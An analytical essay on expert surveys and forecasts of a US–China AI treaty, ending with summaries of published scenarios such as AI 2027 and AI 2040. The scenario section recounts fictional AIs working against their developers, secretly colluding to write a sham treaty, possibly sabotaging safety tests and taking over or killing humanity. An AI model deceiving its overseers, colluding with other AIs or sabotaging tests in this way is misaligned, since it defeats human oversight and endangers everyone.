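A Brier score requires a numerical probability, so these answers cannot be given one. If no treaty is in force in 2035, a respondent who meant 20% by "unlikely" should score sixteen times as badly as one who meant 5%, but should score better if there is a treaty. An analyst could assign a probability to each word, but would have to do so before the outcome is known, and the scores would then reflect the analyst's choice of numbers as much as the respondents' judgement.

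Verbal answers are more useful for tracking opinion over time, if a survey repeats the same question. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) does this in an annual survey of strategists. The share who expect China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years rose from 50% to 65% and then 70% over three rounds, and the share who "strongly agree" rose from 15% to 21% in the last year. Nobody can turn these figures into a probability of war, but they show that this group has become more worried or that its membership has changed. A second round of the CFR survey could track opinion on an AI treaty in the same way.

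### Fragmented governance and the US–China route

For the question behind the 80% figure, respondents used a slider to describe the world in 2035. One end represented all major countries following common rules with enforcement mechanisms, and the other represented each major country having its own competing framework. The median answer was 29 and the mean was 32, where 100 is fully coherent.

CFR counts everyone who gave a score below 50 as expecting fragmentation. That group includes the 52% who scored below 30 and at least 28% who scored between 30 and 49, a range that could describe a world with some important common rules. A score of 29 out of 100 also doesn't mean a 29% chance of a treaty. If the United States, China and a few others agreed to cap training runs but disagreed about everything else, a respondent might reasonably score that world at 35, even though the treaty would satisfy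 CFR's other question.

CFR also asked what would most likely have driven a binding multilateral framework, if one emerges by 2035. The most popular answer was a US–China bilateral agreement, ahead of the United States and its close partners, the European Union, a UN-led process, a coalition of states from the Global South, a private-sector initiative that governments later adopt, and "other". Brandt and Segal say a plurality chose this answer but don't give the share, which with seven options could be as low as 15%.

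The answer is also conditional on a binding framework being reached, so a respondent who thinks there is only a 2% chance of one could still pick the US–China route as the most likely. Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, holds a view that fits this pattern. In CFR's *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published in September 2026, he calls a deal "extremely unlikely today" but thinks Washington can take steps that make one more likely later.

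If the wider treaty took as long as the High Seas Treaty to go from adoption to entry into force, states would have to adopt it by the middle of 2033 to meet CFR's deadline, and Washington and Beijing would have to reach their bilateral agreement first. A treaty negotiated by a few powers can take effect much faster. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests and opened it to all other states, and it took effect about two months after they signed it.

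How much a US–China agreement would achieve depends on how many others can build frontier AI by then. For 2035, 46% of respondents expect only two or three actors to have that ability, while 54% expect it to spread to dozens of states and private groups. Only 10% chose a score near the middle. A bilateral deal would cover most of what matters if the ability stays concentrated. If it spreads, the two governments would have to bring in many other countries quickly, or development would move elsewhere. Age accounts for part of the split, with 61% of respondents aged 35 to 49 expecting concentration, against 32% of those 65 and over.

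### The claim about accidents

More than 70% of respondents think a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, as Brandt and Segal correctly report on the full results page. CFR's summary article misstates this finding, claiming that more than 70% "say a serious AI accident is the most likely trigger for change". The questionnaire did not ask which trigger was most likely. It listed seven possible events and asked respondents to rate how much each would shift their estimates "if it occurred within the next three years". Brandt and Segal report the same figure for the adoption of a binding treaty, which would make governance more coherent almost by definition, so a high rating does not show that an event is the most likely trigger.

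An event can make an agreement much more likely without being on the most likely path to one. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious accident before 2035, and that an accident would raise the chance of a treaty from 5% to 15%. The path through an accident contributes 20% × 15% = 3 percentage points to the overall chance of a treaty, and the path without one contributes 80% × 5% = 4 points. This respondent would tell CFR that an accident would help a lot, but would expect a treaty, if one comes, to come without an accident. To identify the most likely trigger, CFR would also have needed to ask how likely each event is, preferably as a numerical probability, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel does in its repeated surveys.

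The 70% also covers shifts of any size. A respondent who moved from 29 to 35 on the slider after an accident would expect more coherent governance, but not necessarily a binding agreement. Only 9% think an accident would make little difference, which leaves up to a fifth who think it would fragment governance further. They may have been thinking of a particular kind of event, because CFR's item includes a "security incident with international repercussions". A failure that frightens every government equally could bring them together, while a cyberattack by one country's AI on another's power grid could end the talks.

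Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. CFR's respondents said only that an accident would help, not that one was necessary. The survey is therefore weak evidence that governments will wait for a disaster, and it gives no estimate of when one might come.

Respondents were less united about "military conflict or acute crisis between the U.S. and China", which 53% think would fragment governance. This item, too, combines different events. A war would probably rule out an agreement for years, but a crisis short of war might not. The U.S. and the Soviet Union set up their hotline and concluded the test ban within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. The 53% may consist largely of people who pictured a war. If they also share the Atlantic Council respondents' expectations about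 Taiwan, they have a strong reason, unrelated to AI, to doubt that a treaty will be reached.

### Other surveys of foreign policy specialists

Two other American organisations surveyed specialists at around the same time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a survey of people with experience in defence, intelligence and diplomacy. It had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Surveying the Experts*, questioned former US officials and other China specialists. Neither organisation reported a forecast of an AI treaty, nor did the Atlantic Council, so the table gives the closest result from each.

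| Survey | Dates | Respondents | Nearest question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt and Segal | April–June 2026 | 362, through CFR's networks | How coherent will AI governance be by 2035? | Median of 29 out of 100 |
| Atlantic Council | November–December 2025 | 447, from 72 countries | Where will international cooperation grow most by 2036? | 20% say technology governance |
| Institute for Security and Technology | April–July 2026 | 111 US national security professionals | Which measures on AI in nuclear command do you support? | 72% back confidence-building measures, 62% red lines |
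| Lin and colleagues | December 2025 | 79 US specialists on China | Will both countries keep their late-2025 trade commitments? | 3% say both will keep all of them |

In the Atlantic Council survey, technology governance came narrowly ahead of climate change, but it needed only a fifth of the answers to do so because climate change had fallen from 49% to 19% in two years. Although this result looks the most hopeful, the question is about relative growth, so a respondent could choose technology governance while expecting very little cooperation on anything. Of the same group, 71% expect the United Nations to lose influence.

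The 72% figure reflects what the national security professionals would like and is not a forecast. Majorities favour red lines on particular uses of AI and confidence-building measures, such as notifications and hotlines, that reduce the risk of misunderstanding. According to the institute, this support "coexists with low confidence that institutions are prepared to deliver" such guardrails. More than half (54%) expect AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China.

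The same survey shows that specialists will give numerical forecasts when asked. The median respondent's best guess for the arrival of artificial general intelligence was 2032, and 40% saw at least a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least ten million people by 2050. A third expected AI to escape human control permanently within ten years. CFR could also have asked for the probability of a treaty by 2030 and by 2035.

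Lin and colleagues asked 17 questions, none of them about AI, but their respondents know the most about the US-China relationship, which CFR's respondents think matters most. They split almost evenly on whether relations would become more cooperative in 2026, become more antagonistic or stay about the same. They were much more pessimistic about whether the two governments would keep their promises. A third thought neither was likely to meet the trade commitments Trump and Xi had made in Busan, and just over half expected each to keep some and fall short on others. Under an earlier deal, China had bought only 58% of the American exports it promised to buy. These doubts count against an informal promise of restraint on AI more than against a treaty with inspections, because inspections are meant for countries that don't trust each other.

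In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*, Henry and Shattuck draw on discussions among specialists at a University of Pennsylvania conference in October 2025. They conclude that differences between the American, European and Chinese systems make broad, universal treaties "nearly impossible". They recommend narrow commitments that governments can check, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command and leaving one another's AI infrastructure alone in peacetime. The national security professionals favour similar red lines, but they agree that reliable ways to verify the role of AI in nuclear command do not yet exist. A binding US–China ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions would therefore fail the verification test for now, and it would not restrict the training of frontier models.

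## Forecasts that depend on an accident, a thaw or fast AI progress

More than 70% of respondents to the Council on Foreign Relations survey thought that a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, but the survey had no question about how much more likely it would make a treaty. Answering that requires a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another happens first. Forecasters have published few of these about AI agreements. Some of the earliest are from 2023, and several of the questions asked then now have answers.

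### The AI Pathways workshop

In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute gathered about 20 people for two days to work out which policies would most reduce the risk from AI. The institute had recently published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on leading AI development. Some participants were experienced Metaculus forecasters and others were specialists in AI or AI policy. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and Metaculus warned readers not to treat the medians as authoritative.

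The organisers started with four scenarios for 2030. In "The Pause Perdures", society has chosen to stop at systems not much more capable than GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time. In "Gatekeeper", a multinational organisation controls the only superintelligent system, and a global agency stops anyone from building a rival. In "Accelerando, Diminuendo", competing companies hand more and more decisions to AI until the human population starts to shrink. In "Crash on Takeoff", a company secretly uses AI to improve itself, and humanity is extinct by 2030.

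Participants also wrote a story about how the pause might happen. In the story, terrorists use a language model to blackmail politicians in several countries in 2026, and the press coverage pushes governments to act. The United States proposes a treaty banning training runs above about 10²⁸ FLOP, a limit ten thousand times higher than the one in MIRI's draft. China resists, then joins because it would otherwise lose access to AI chips.

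The story assumes that export controls have left China at least five years behind, without a model as good as GPT-4. This was badly wrong. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), the open-source Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks on its own. An offer of American chips would still appeal to Beijing, but a country this close to the frontier can ask for much more in return for a treaty.

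The median forecast was a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty by 2030 requiring each to be open with the other about large training runs. The treaty would impose a duty to monitor, but the forecast required only signatures and did not mention verification. If "by 2030" means before 2030 begins, 16% implies a hazard rate of about 2.6% a year. At that rate, the chance of a signing between December 2026 and the start of 2030 is about 8%, slightly below the 11% found by extending Metaculus' newer question on limiting frontier AI to the start of 2030.

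Several of the workshop's other forecasts can already be compared with events.

| Event | Forecast in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source equivalent of GPT-4 by 2027 | 45% | Yes, with years to spare |
| Required reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% | President Biden ordered it in October 2023; President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| Both candidates discuss AI meaningfully in a 2024 US presidential debate | 40% | No |
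| Three of the largest labs jointly commit to constrain AI development or deployment before 2027 | 50% | Depends on the criteria |

The last result is uncertain because of a promise that sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its most severe risks below limits they would set themselves. Whether this counts as a commitment to constrain development depends on how strict the judge is, because a company had to slow down only if it decided that its own limit had been crossed.

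The participants underestimated how quickly open models would improve and how soon the US government would require reports. However, neither development needed a foreign government's consent, so these errors are weak evidence that 16% was too low for a treaty. The participants were right to expect little from Congress. In early December 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's crowd forecasters put the chance of a substantive federal AI law by the new year at 1%, according to its *Forecasted Questions* (2025).

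Workshop participants estimated a 30% chance that the United States would limit the computation used for training by 2025 if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first, and a 10% chance otherwise. They often reasoned that a "warning shot" would make politicians consider policies they had previously dismissed. The definition of a moderate catastrophe was broad, covering any AI disaster that led a minister or similarly senior official from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. Participants thought there was an 80% chance of one by 2030.

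These numbers are slightly inconsistent. At a constant rate, an 80% chance by 2030 implies about a one-in-three chance by the start of 2025, so the overall chance of limits by then should have been about 17% (a third of 30% plus two-thirds of 10%). But participants gave limits on computation only a 15% chance by 2027, two years later. The gap is small, and different people may have answered the two questions. Still, people can easily make this mistake with conditional forecasts because they rarely check them against their other answers.

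### The "risk awareness moment"

Also in 2023, the Bristol AI Safety Centre published a forecast based on the researcher Oliver Guest's idea of a "risk awareness moment", a point after which people are so worried about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures become possible, "though not inevitable". A disaster, a speech or a scientific result could bring it about. The forecast covers only policy elites, not the general public.

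Guest's proposed agreement, CHARTS, would ban risky training runs in the United States and China and verify the ban with chips that record large runs. The forecast estimates the chance that there will be enough time to put CHARTS in place while it can still reduce the risk of extinction.

The forecast put a 44% chance on American policy elites already being in a risk awareness moment in 2023. For Chinese elites, the figure is 57% in the body of the report and 54% in the summary. If the moment had not yet come, there was a 60% chance that it would by 2026. Negotiations would then take about four years. The agreement would probably come into force within another six months, and full oversight might take six to twelve months to set up. The forecast compares this schedule with a review of estimates for transformative AI, defined as AI that could raise global economic growth above 20% a year.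 The review put the chance of its arrival at 10% by 2025 and 50% by 2045. The forecast concludes that there is "at least a 40% chance" of enough time before transformative AI arrives.

It is unclear whether China and the United States both have to be alarmed, though one passage says that either would be enough. If the two estimates for 2023 are independent, the chance that at least one country was alarmed is 76%, and the chance that both were is only 25%. If alarm in one country always spread to the other whenever possible, the chances would be 57% for at least one and 44% for both. Whether one country or both must be alarmed therefore matters more than any of the evidence about what officials were saying.

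The four-year estimate has a better basis. Guest averaged the negotiating times of five groups of past agreements, got 4.5 years, and shortened that, reasoning that frightened governments would hurry. The average would be about 3.3 years without the safeguards agreements that richer countries made with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which took more than nine years on average. The Bristol author's own first guess was one to two years.

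On these numbers, time is probably not the main obstacle. If alarm arrived in 2026, oversight could be working by about 2031, and drawing a straight line between the review's two dates gives only a 22% chance of transformative AI by then. The weakest step is from alarm to negotiation, because the forecast allows time for talks without estimating whether they will happen. Guest had put the chance of serious negotiations at about 40%, even with policy elites and the public alarmed in both countries and advocates pushing hard for an agreement. Multiplying that by the forecast's minimum 40% chance of enough time gives 16%, which matches the workshop's figure by coincidence.

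The forecast is also almost impossible to score, and three years on, nobody can say whether the 44% was too high. Extreme measures by governments would show that the moment had come, but it could also come without them, because it only makes such measures "possible". A usable version would replace the moment with something observable, such as both governments appointing negotiators with a mandate to discuss limits on training.

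### The expert panel on AI harm

Accidents are easier to define. The Forecasting Research Institute asks about them in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who forecast AI developments every month. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, and a large sample of the American public. Its surveys have covered subjects from robotics to security and geopolitics.

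The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives forecasts of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert put the chance of such an event by the end of 2050 at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. If one does happen, the experts thought there was a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. Multiplying these by 62% gives overall chances of about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

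Other experts seem much more worried. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 specialists in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. They gave 18 of these risks a more than 10% chance each of catastrophic outcomes by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if the world carried on as usual. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 85%. They are not independent, and losses that build up over years might not count as an event for LEAP, but the gap is large enough that LEAP's 31% by 2035 could still be much too low.

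The kind of event will also matter for diplomacy. LEAP's forecasters most often expected errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems. An AI software failure that blacks out several countries could give governments a shared reason to act. A crash that kills 60 passengers on an automated train would also count, but it would more likely lead to new railway rules than to limits on training frontier models.

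In the same wave, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, rising to 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released both models. Later in June, Axios reported that the Trump administration was still debating how best to release them.

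A government that already restricts its own companies would give up less by signing a treaty, so such restrictions should make a treaty somewhat more likely. But the June directive shows that the effect could be small or negative. It kept foreigners away from American models without limiting what Anthropic could build, which Beijing could reasonably see as a competitive move.

### What an accident would have to do

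The published results of Wave 9 give the chance of a harm event but no chance of a treaty after one. A rule called the law of total probability shows what that chance would have to be for other forecasts to make sense. It says that the overall probability of a treaty is an average of its probabilities with and without an accident, weighted by how likely each case is. Writing T for a treaty, A for an accident, and the vertical bar for "given":

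P(T) = P(A) × P(T | A) + P(no A) × P(T | no A)

Take LEAP's 31% for the accident by 2035 and Metaculus forecasters' 25% for a treaty that binds both the United States and China by then. Suppose the chance of a treaty without an accident is 10%. Then:

0.25 = 0.31 × P(T | A) + 0.69 × 0.10

P(T | A) = (0.25 − 0.069) / 0.31 ≈ 0.58

The chance of a treaty after an accident would have to be 58% if the chance without one is 10%, or about 36% if the chance without one is 20%. So anyone who accepts both the 25% chance of a treaty and the 31% chance of an accident has to accept either that a treaty is fairly likely even if nothing goes badly wrong, or that an accident would be followed by a treaty more often than not.

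None of these results is anyone's forecast. The 25% and the 31% come from different groups, about eight months apart, and the formula has to hold only for the probabilities of a single person. Multiplying two medians, as in 62% × 50%, also doesn't generally give the median of the individual products.

A bigger problem is that the formula doesn't account for the order of events. If the two countries conclude a treaty in 2029 and an accident follows in 2033, the formula counts this as a treaty "with" an accident, though the accident cannot have helped bring it about. An accident in late 2034 would also leave almost no time to negotiate. If an accident can only help when it comes at least four years before the deadline, in line with Guest's estimate, the relevant chance is the 16% for an accident by 2031. If the chance of a treaty without such an accident is 10%, P(T | A) is about 107%, which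 is impossible. If it is 20%, P(T | A) is about 52%.

Someone who gives a treaty a 10% chance without an early accident therefore can't reach 25% overall just by assuming that an accident would make a treaty far more likely. The accident would also have to be much likelier than LEAP's experts think, or governments would have to negotiate much faster than Guest expected. The 1963 test ban shows that governments sometimes do negotiate that fast.

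### A thaw between Washington and Beijing

The same formula applies if A is a thaw in relations between the United States and China. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a lasting thaw by 2035, and only a 2% chance of a treaty without one, since hostile governments seldom accept each other's inspectors. For the overall chance of a treaty to be 25%, the chance given a thaw would have to be about 60%.

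Part of the 60% comes from how one defines a thaw, not from a thaw making a treaty more likely. If two rivals sign a treaty that lets inspectors into their data centres, most people would call that a thaw even if relations had been poor until the week before. Under that definition, almost every treaty counts as part of a thaw, whatever caused it. To avoid this, a forecaster should define a thaw by events that precede the treaty and don't involve AI limits, such as a lasting cut in tariffs or regular talks between the two militaries.

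A weak definition causes the opposite problem. According to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, the two heads of state agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. If that counts as a thaw, the condition has already been met, and forecasters who accepted the 60% figure should have raised their forecasts most of the way to it. The Metaculus question on a US–China agreement to limit frontier AI stood at 9% in June, so its forecasters evidently did not think that a promise to talk made limits likely before 2029.

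### Fast AI progress

An accident or a thaw should make a treaty more likely. It is hard to say whether fast AI progress would make one more or less likely, because it would alarm governments but also leave them less time to act. When LEAP's forecasters explained their estimates of catastrophe, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because policy has less time to adapt, but some expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could happen.

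A rough calculation shows how much alarm would have to raise the yearly rate of reaching a treaty to make up for the time lost to fast AI progress. Suppose that with slow progress the rate is 3% a year for the nine years to the end of 2035, a total chance of 24%, and that fast progress ends the opportunity after four years. To keep the chance at 24%, the yearly rate would have to be 2.25 times as high. If a treaty takes at least two years to prepare, the useful time shrinks from seven years to two, and the rate would have to be 3.5 times as high. If governments need four years, the opportunity ends before they have any useful time, however alarmed they are.

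Some evidence suggests that AI progress changes what people expect of governments. In April and May 2023, for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 22 people with opposing views debate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Six of the more worried participants lowered their estimates during the study. Three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had paid more attention to the risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. They meant society's response in general rather than a treaty, and three people are too few to establish how large the effect is.

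The chance of fast progress is also uncertain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, the chance of it happening by 2039 was 25%, and by 2050 it was 50%, which makes the overall chance by 2039 about 20%. The panel may be underestimating the pace of progress. In the same survey, experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours, with 80% success. One of Anthropic's models reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

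LEAP has also published a figure for "rapid" progress by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the survey asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030. The figure is therefore not a probability of rapid progress. Someone who sees a 30% chance of rapid progress that everybody would recognise could answer 30%, and so could someone who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid".

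The catastrophe forecasts give an indirect estimate of the chance of rapid AI progress. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, the median expert in Wave 9 gave 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Without any condition, the figure is 2%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). If progress could only be slow or rapid, these numbers would imply a 25% chance that it is rapid. The figures for 2030 are 0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if it is rapid and 0.3% without any condition, which imply 24%. The close match is partly luck, since these are medians and progress could also fall between the two scenarios.

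### Conditional probability and cause

A conditional probability is how likely a treaty is in futures where an accident happens. The causal effect of the accident is the difference it makes compared with an otherwise identical future without it. The two can be very different because futures with an accident also tend to differ in other ways.

Fast progress could produce such a gap even if accidents had no influence on governments. Suppose there is a 25% chance of fast progress, in which case an accident and a treaty each have a 60% chance. If progress is slow, an accident has a 21% chance and a treaty 13%. Suppose also that within each case, a treaty is equally likely with or without an accident. The overall chances are then 31% for an accident and 25% for a treaty, as before, but the chance of a treaty is 36% in futures with an accident and 20% in futures without one.

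Rapid progress accounts for the whole difference here, because it makes both accidents and treaties more common. The figures are the same as in the earlier example, where the accident seemed to cause the difference. The conditional figure would still be useful to someone who knew nothing about the pace of AI, who should raise the chance of a treaty from 25% to 36% on hearing of an accident. But anyone who already knew that progress was rapid should stay at 60%, because the accident would add no information.

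The bias can also hide a real effect. AI Pathways participants gave a 90% chance that AI systems built on language models would improve themselves if their access to the models was unrestricted, and a 67% chance if it was restricted. If governments restrict access only once self-improvement looks close, the 67% applies to unusually dangerous futures, and the restrictions would lower the chance of self-improvement by more than 23 points. Forecasts could understate the effect of treaties in the same way if governments negotiate only when AI already looks very dangerous.

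Even after the fact, only one of a pair of opposite conditional forecasts can be scored, because only one of the two conditions comes true. Metaculus, for example, asked how likely a US–China AI treaty was if TikTok was banned or forcibly sold, and how likely it was otherwise. The condition of a ban or forced sale was met and no treaty followed, so the 1% forecast for that case scored well. Metaculus annulled the other question, as it does when a condition fails, so nobody will ever know whether its 5% forecast was good.

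Better forecasters might still produce better conditional estimates. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that AI systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. A treaty forecast would also have to account for combinations of conditions, since an accident could end a thaw and fast progress could make an accident more likely. Rosenberg and colleagues ran into this problem with their own questions, because they knew how participants would change their minds after each event but not after several together.

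## AI 2027 and other published scenarios that contain an international agreement

Scenario writers can deal with combinations of conditions by choosing one outcome for each and working out what follows. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) is the best-known scenario about AI. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project. In both of its endings, the United States and China reach an agreement, but only after superintelligent AI systems have taken over most of the negotiating.

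AI 2027 follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. OpenBrain automates its coding in March 2027, and by September it has Agent-4, a system better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, and in October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives then votes six to four, either to keep using Agent-4 (the "race" ending) or to stop and reassess (the "slowdown" ending).

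### The treaties in the two endings

In AI 2027, American diplomats first consider an arms control treaty for AI in August 2027, before the scenario splits into two endings. China is interested in a treaty because it is behind the US in AI, but its approaches to US officials fail.

In the race ending, China's leader offers major concessions in November 2027 in return for a treaty to pause AI development. He fears that the United States could use AI to overthrow his government, and Chinese safety researchers have made him afraid of the AI systems themselves. OpenBrain's leaders ask the American president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees with them. The two countries reach a deal only in 2029 (the story gives no month), after filling their arsenals with robotic weapons. Their superintelligent AIs propose that both countries replace them with Consensus-1, a jointly designed successor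 meant to serve everyone. Under international monitoring, each country replaces the chips that ran its old system. *AI 2027* calls the deal "a sham" because the two AIs have built Consensus-1 to pursue their own goals, and in mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone.

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds models whose reasoning people can read. It loses its lead by doing so, but the US government gives it the computing power of its American rivals, leaving it with five times as much as China's DeepCent. China now wants a mutual slowdown. In December 2027, diplomats discuss a halt, a joint research project and an international regulator. They also have several ways to check compliance, including spying, inspectors who confirm that chips are switched off, and devices that report what each chip is doing. The talks fail because neither government wants to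 be seen giving in, and neither is convinced that the devices would stop the other from cheating.

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the United States and China agree on a treaty in July 2028. By then both countries have superintelligent AIs that steer the negotiations. China's AI secretly tells the American AI that it doesn't care about China and will help in exchange for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs then write a public treaty as cover. Under the treaty, factories switch to tamper-evident chips that can run only AI that complies with it, and the two countries replace their old chips at the same pace so that neither gains by backing out. By October the new chips are a significant minority of the total, and both sides are complying. The White House knows about the secret bargain, but the Chinese government doesn't. Around 2030, AI systems help overthrow the Chinese government.

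On paper, the 2028 treaty would pass all four tests of a substantive agreement. The 2029 deal might pass too, if the two governments made it legally binding. Either would probably count for the Metaculus question about signing a treaty before 2030. So someone who took *AI 2027* literally would give that question a probability close to 100%, while giving almost no chance to a treaty that people negotiate before superintelligence exists. The 26% that Metaculus forecasters gave in autumn 2025 covers both kinds of treaty, although only the earlier kind could prevent the disaster in the race ending.

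### What has to happen first

Both endings require AI to automate AI research within about two and a half years of the scenario's publication. They also require a close race between OpenBrain and DeepCent. In mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind, similar to Finke's real-world estimate of seven months. It narrows the gap to two months mainly by stealing one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027.

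In AI 2027, the close race makes China keen on a treaty but does not persuade the United States. In October 2027, American officials are reluctant to pause because DeepCent is only two months behind. A month later in the race ending, DeepCent is three months behind, and the president refuses to pause because the United States is winning. The story gives little support to forecasters who expect a change in the American lead to make Washington more willing.

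Evidence of misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) plays only a limited part in bringing about the treaty. It persuades OpenBrain to slow down in one ending, but seven months of diplomacy still produce nothing. The two governments finally change their minds because of public support, unease about the speed of progress, and a convincing case from their AIs that verification will work. The treaty therefore depends on trust in the AIs. In June 2028, American diplomats warn that the Chinese system is probably misaligned and suggest tests. China runs them and gets a reassuring result, so it relies on the system's advice, even though the system may have sabotaged the tests.

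The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes one of these conditions by giving OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind it. This would probably make an agreement harder to reach, because the US government would have to restrain three companies before it could promise China a pause.

### What the authors say about its probability

Kokotajlo and his co-authors call the scenario their best guess and say they aimed for predictive accuracy. However, they give no probability for either treaty, and they warn that their uncertainty grows substantially after 2026. They thought the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

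The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from a similar starting point, and they think it makes optimistic assumptions about how easily developers can align AI. The 2029 deal in the race ending is therefore somewhat better evidence of what they expected than the 2028 treaty in the slowdown ending.

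*AI 2027* is named for the year its authors thought most likely for artificial general intelligence, but their medians were later. Hamamoto (2026) reports in *What Is AI 2040?* that Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when they finished the scenario, and the others' ranged from 2031 to 2035. In July 2025, the team pushed back its median for a superhuman coder by a year and a half. A year later, Kokotajlo put the median for full automation of AI research at the end of 2028 in an interview for the *80,000 Hours Podcast* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

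These revisions matter for the treaty because its timing depends on AI progress. In the slowdown ending, the treaty comes about eleven months after AI can do all the work of AI researchers. If AI reaches that point at the end of 2028, the same interval puts the treaty in late November 2029, just before Metaculus's 2030 deadline. A two-month delay would make it miss the deadline. The authors have not made this forecast, but it shows how much an estimate for a fixed year can depend on the assumed speed of AI progress.

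### A treaty before superintelligence

The group's next major scenario, *AI 2040*, was published in July 2026 and puts the agreement before superintelligence. *AI 2040* presents its main story, the Plan A mentioned earlier, as a recommendation and not a prediction. In this story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal, compared with 2027 in the earlier scenario. The three-year difference is a poor measure of how much the authors' views have changed. Hamamoto explains that each scenario started from a different lead author's median forecast, and that Kokotajlo still expects faster progress than Plan A shows.

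AI is the dominant issue in the American election of 2028, and in 2029 the president proposes to end the race and China accepts. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare their major purchases and sales of chips, and each country sends inspectors to the other. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its computing power. All new training stops, while existing models keep running in data centres fitted with devices that detect training. Most other countries then join.

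In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed to the new scenario, explains why China might agree to a deal. He writes that its leaders share American worries about losing control, and that an enforced tie would help them because they are losing the race. He also says that America is wise "by narrative fiat" in the scenario, while its rivals have to behave believably. Plan A is therefore an argument that China would accept an American offer, but not evidence that Washington would make one. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the 2027 talks broke down at that step.

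Talks fail in "Plan C", another scenario in the same publication. The president promises strong regulation and spends a year talking to China, other governments and company leaders. China insists on checking compliance itself, but the United States won't let Chinese inspectors into its data centres. The leading American company pauses reluctantly and starts again when its competitors catch up. The clearest difference from Plan A, where talks succeed, is that the American government refuses to let the inspectors in.

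*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, presents five scenarios. In one of them, investors become wary of huge data centres, major incidents remain rare, and governments work through the OECD towards a voluntary framework on biosecurity. This is more ordinary diplomacy, and the framework would fail the test for legal force.

| Scenario | Date of agreement | What prompts it | Content | State of AI |
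|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | July 2028 | Secret bargain between AIs, public support | Chips that run only compliant AI | Superintelligent since April 2028 |
| *AI 2027*, race | 2029 | Arms build-up, proposal by AIs | Jointly designed AI replaces both sides' systems | Superintelligent since December 2027 |
| Plan A | 2029 | Fear of losing control | Chip declarations, inspections, training pause | A year or so from superintelligence |
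| Plan C | None | American promise of regulation | Talks fail over inspectors | Close to automating AI research |
| CFG | Not specified | Interest in resilience | Voluntary biosecurity framework | Investment harder to secure |

The first four rows come from one group with overlapping authors, so their similarities are not independent evidence.

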